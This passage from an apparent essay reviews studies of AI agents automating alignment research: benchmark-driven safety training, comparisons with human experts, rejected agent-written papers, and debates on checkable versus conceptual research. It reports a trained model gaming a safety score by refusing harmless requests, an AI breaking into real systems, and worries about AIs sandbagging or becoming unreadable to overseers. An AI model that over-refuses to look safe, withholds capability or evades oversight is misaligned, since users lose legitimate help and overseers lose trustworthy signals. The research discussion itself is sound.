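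The variety of benchmarks seems to have made this possible. When the agents could see their score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. Extra searching also helped less than one would expect from the scores. In the deception audits, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The gains may have plateaued, or the test may have been too small to detect further ones.

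Chen's team also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each, and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

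The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Alignment researchers would also look bad if they were judged on their first guesses. Cost is a better argument for the agents, which cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the study paid people.

In a separate test that bears more closely on Clark's question, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but this effect disappeared within about 20 methods. In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a great deal. The August agents ran on a newer model and began with a survey of the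 literature, and either change could have provided the same benefit as the earlier suggestions.

In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some training with alignment-relevant data, and the audits covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

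The scores also don't show whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which nobody tested. The check on general ability could detect only a collapse, so scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, without triggering a rejection. Agents need a benchmark to improve against, and a failure can be too new or too rare to have one. Claude Mythos 5, for example, broke into real systems in a kind of exercise that Anthropic had never tested.

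People also had to anticipate how a search might go wrong. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had included a check for this because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. The best submission that passed every check got 22 points.

### Whether any of the ideas came from outside

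Neither study was designed to compare imported methods with others, and the August one could hardly have done so, because its 28 participants were specialists who had already published on these failures in AI safety. The only human proposal that Chen and colleagues reproduce in full concerns deception, and all the earlier work it cites is about machine learning. The agents' best method for deception had much the same core, since both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. So the study shows that agents can beat specialists at proposing the kind of methods specialists propose, but it doesn't show how a psychologist who studies lying would have done.

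The agents' reading had the same limits. The survey covered general techniques for safety training, methods and benchmarks for the failure in question, explanations of why the failure arises, and recent related work. But knowledge from outside the field entered through the scoring, because one of the benchmarks for social bias draws on a 2004 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs with names that sounded either white or Black.

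Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas in April drew on information theory and probability. One method ranked examples by how confident the weak model was in its labels, on the theory that confident labels mark the patterns easiest to compress. It recovered 0.68 of the gap. Another estimated the weak model's error rate in different situations and used Bayes' rule to correct its labels, and it recovered 0.78. Both fell short of the top scores, but they show that handing research to agents doesn't necessarily shut out other disciplines. An agent that has read widely may be quicker than a specialist to borrow from a distant field.

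The agents also depended on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the August methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on those of its own answers that don't flatter the user. In one comparison, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap when they had the literature survey and 21% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these two did, so this is weak evidence. It fits the warning from Chen's team that their experiment with human starting points doesn't test whether human ideas help, because all the agents had read the same human papers.

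### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, did far worse on research that nobody could score automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed its work. They gave its paper on personas 2 out of 6 and its paper on tabular data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

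The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

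The agents were also poor at using criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats to their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could train agents on their verdicts, which would give open-ended research a score. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected everything.

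Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to defend, knew that an AI had written them. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, which makes a fault in the set-up less likely. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. Still, the difference between beating 28 specialists in August and the clear rejection here was largely whether a computer could grade the work.

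### What can be checked

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, an online post, draws the same line. It expects agents to automate interpretability, where trained explainers already do some of the analysis. Developers would give an agent several questions about a model's behaviour that take a lot of testing to answer but are easy to check, such as how well the model could do with the best possible prompt. The agent would have to invent a faster way to answer them by reading the network, and developers would test the method on questions the agent had not seen. The post identifies no such test for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) or power-seeking, because the research problem there is to work out what the concepts mean.

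The August agents closed 41% of the gap on power seeking, but they could do so only because other researchers had already turned the concept into scores, so the result is a weaker counterexample than it seems. One of their benchmarks was the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, where an agent can raise its score without settling whether the games measure the kind of power seeking people fear.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them. People can check some research by experiment or formal proof, and he is optimistic about automating that kind. He calls the rest conceptual. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith proposes automating the kind that people can check, doing an enormous amount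 of it, and using the results to automate conceptual research safely. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he accepts that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research, of which philosophy is only a part.

Wen and colleagues similarly hope that better weak-to-strong methods might let people train agents to judge research that has no score, starting from judgements that are only roughly right.

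In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader raised the serious objection that ordinary science also needs conceptual judgement. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both figures, because one experiment measured something else, and somebody had to notice that. Carlsmith replied that once anybody, including an AI, suggests the explanation, people can probably test it. The reader answered that they can check a flaw that an AI points out but can't check its assurance that nothing is missing. This applies to the August study, where the researchers could not have learned from any result that an eleventh failure belonged on the list.

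The other objection was that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Its results eventually appear in hard measures such as revenue, and researchers who fail can try again. Evaluating alignment research depends more on human judgement, which may be wrong, and a bad enough failure may leave nobody able to retry. Carlsmith agrees that this is very possible, but he thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a decent record of judging results. His optimism also depends on the AIs not deliberately holding back what they know.

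### How long the long run is

Sutton's claim is about the long run, and he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first. In chess, the methods he favours took decades to win, and the programs built on human knowledge did no harm in the meantime. Anyone deciding whether to work on a hand-built alignment method needs to know how long it has to last and what happens if it fails before something better arrives.

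If AI systems will take over alignment research, a method that people build now may need to work for only a few years. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* estimates with 66% confidence that agents will be able to develop new approaches to interpretability between 2027 and 2030. The method would need to keep the first automated researchers honest until they produced its replacement. If a general method later outperformed it, that wouldn't count against it, because it would already have served its purpose. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building such researchers won't take major conceptual advances that people can't test. If he is right, a borrowed technique that works on today's models could be enough.

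An opponent would say that this plan relies most on hand-built methods when their task is hardest. Those methods would have to detect whether a system about as able as a top researcher was doing good work, and if they missed a subtle fault, the system's successors could inherit it. Work on hand-built methods also takes time from general ones, as Sutton warned.

An example with invented numbers illustrates where the two sides differ. Suppose a hand-built method has a 5% chance each year of an irreversible failure and never improves. A general method starts at 20%, but its risk halves every year, so the two are equally risky in the third year.

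| Plan | No such failure after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built method throughout | 77% | 60% |
| General method throughout | 66% | 65% |
| Hand-built for three years, then the general method | 83% | 82% |
| The same, but work on the general method starts only after three years | 62% | 56% |

If people could recover from every failure, the general method's bad start would matter little compared with its later advantage, and Sutton's advice would be sound. When failures are permanent, the early years matter as much as the later ones, and the best plan is to use the hand-built method first. But the last row has the worst ten-year result of the four. The case for imported methods therefore depends on whether they delay the general ones, and there is very little evidence on that. The August study gives a small reason for hope, because its agents built on methods people had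 published, and the two approaches did not compete there.

The estimate of a few years could also be too short. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents advanced quickly because each trial took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring them reliably could take many long runs. Alignment research might then speed up more slowly than capabilities research, even with agents doing both, and people would need their hand-built methods for longer. For this kind of reason, Carlsmith considers restraint in developing more capable systems extremely important, even if automating alignment research succeeds.

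People would also have to decide when to stop relying on the older method. Wen and colleagues can still follow their agents' ideas, and checking them takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. A team that could no longer follow the agents' reasoning would have to judge a new method by its scores, and would need another way to tell whether those scores were still meaningful.
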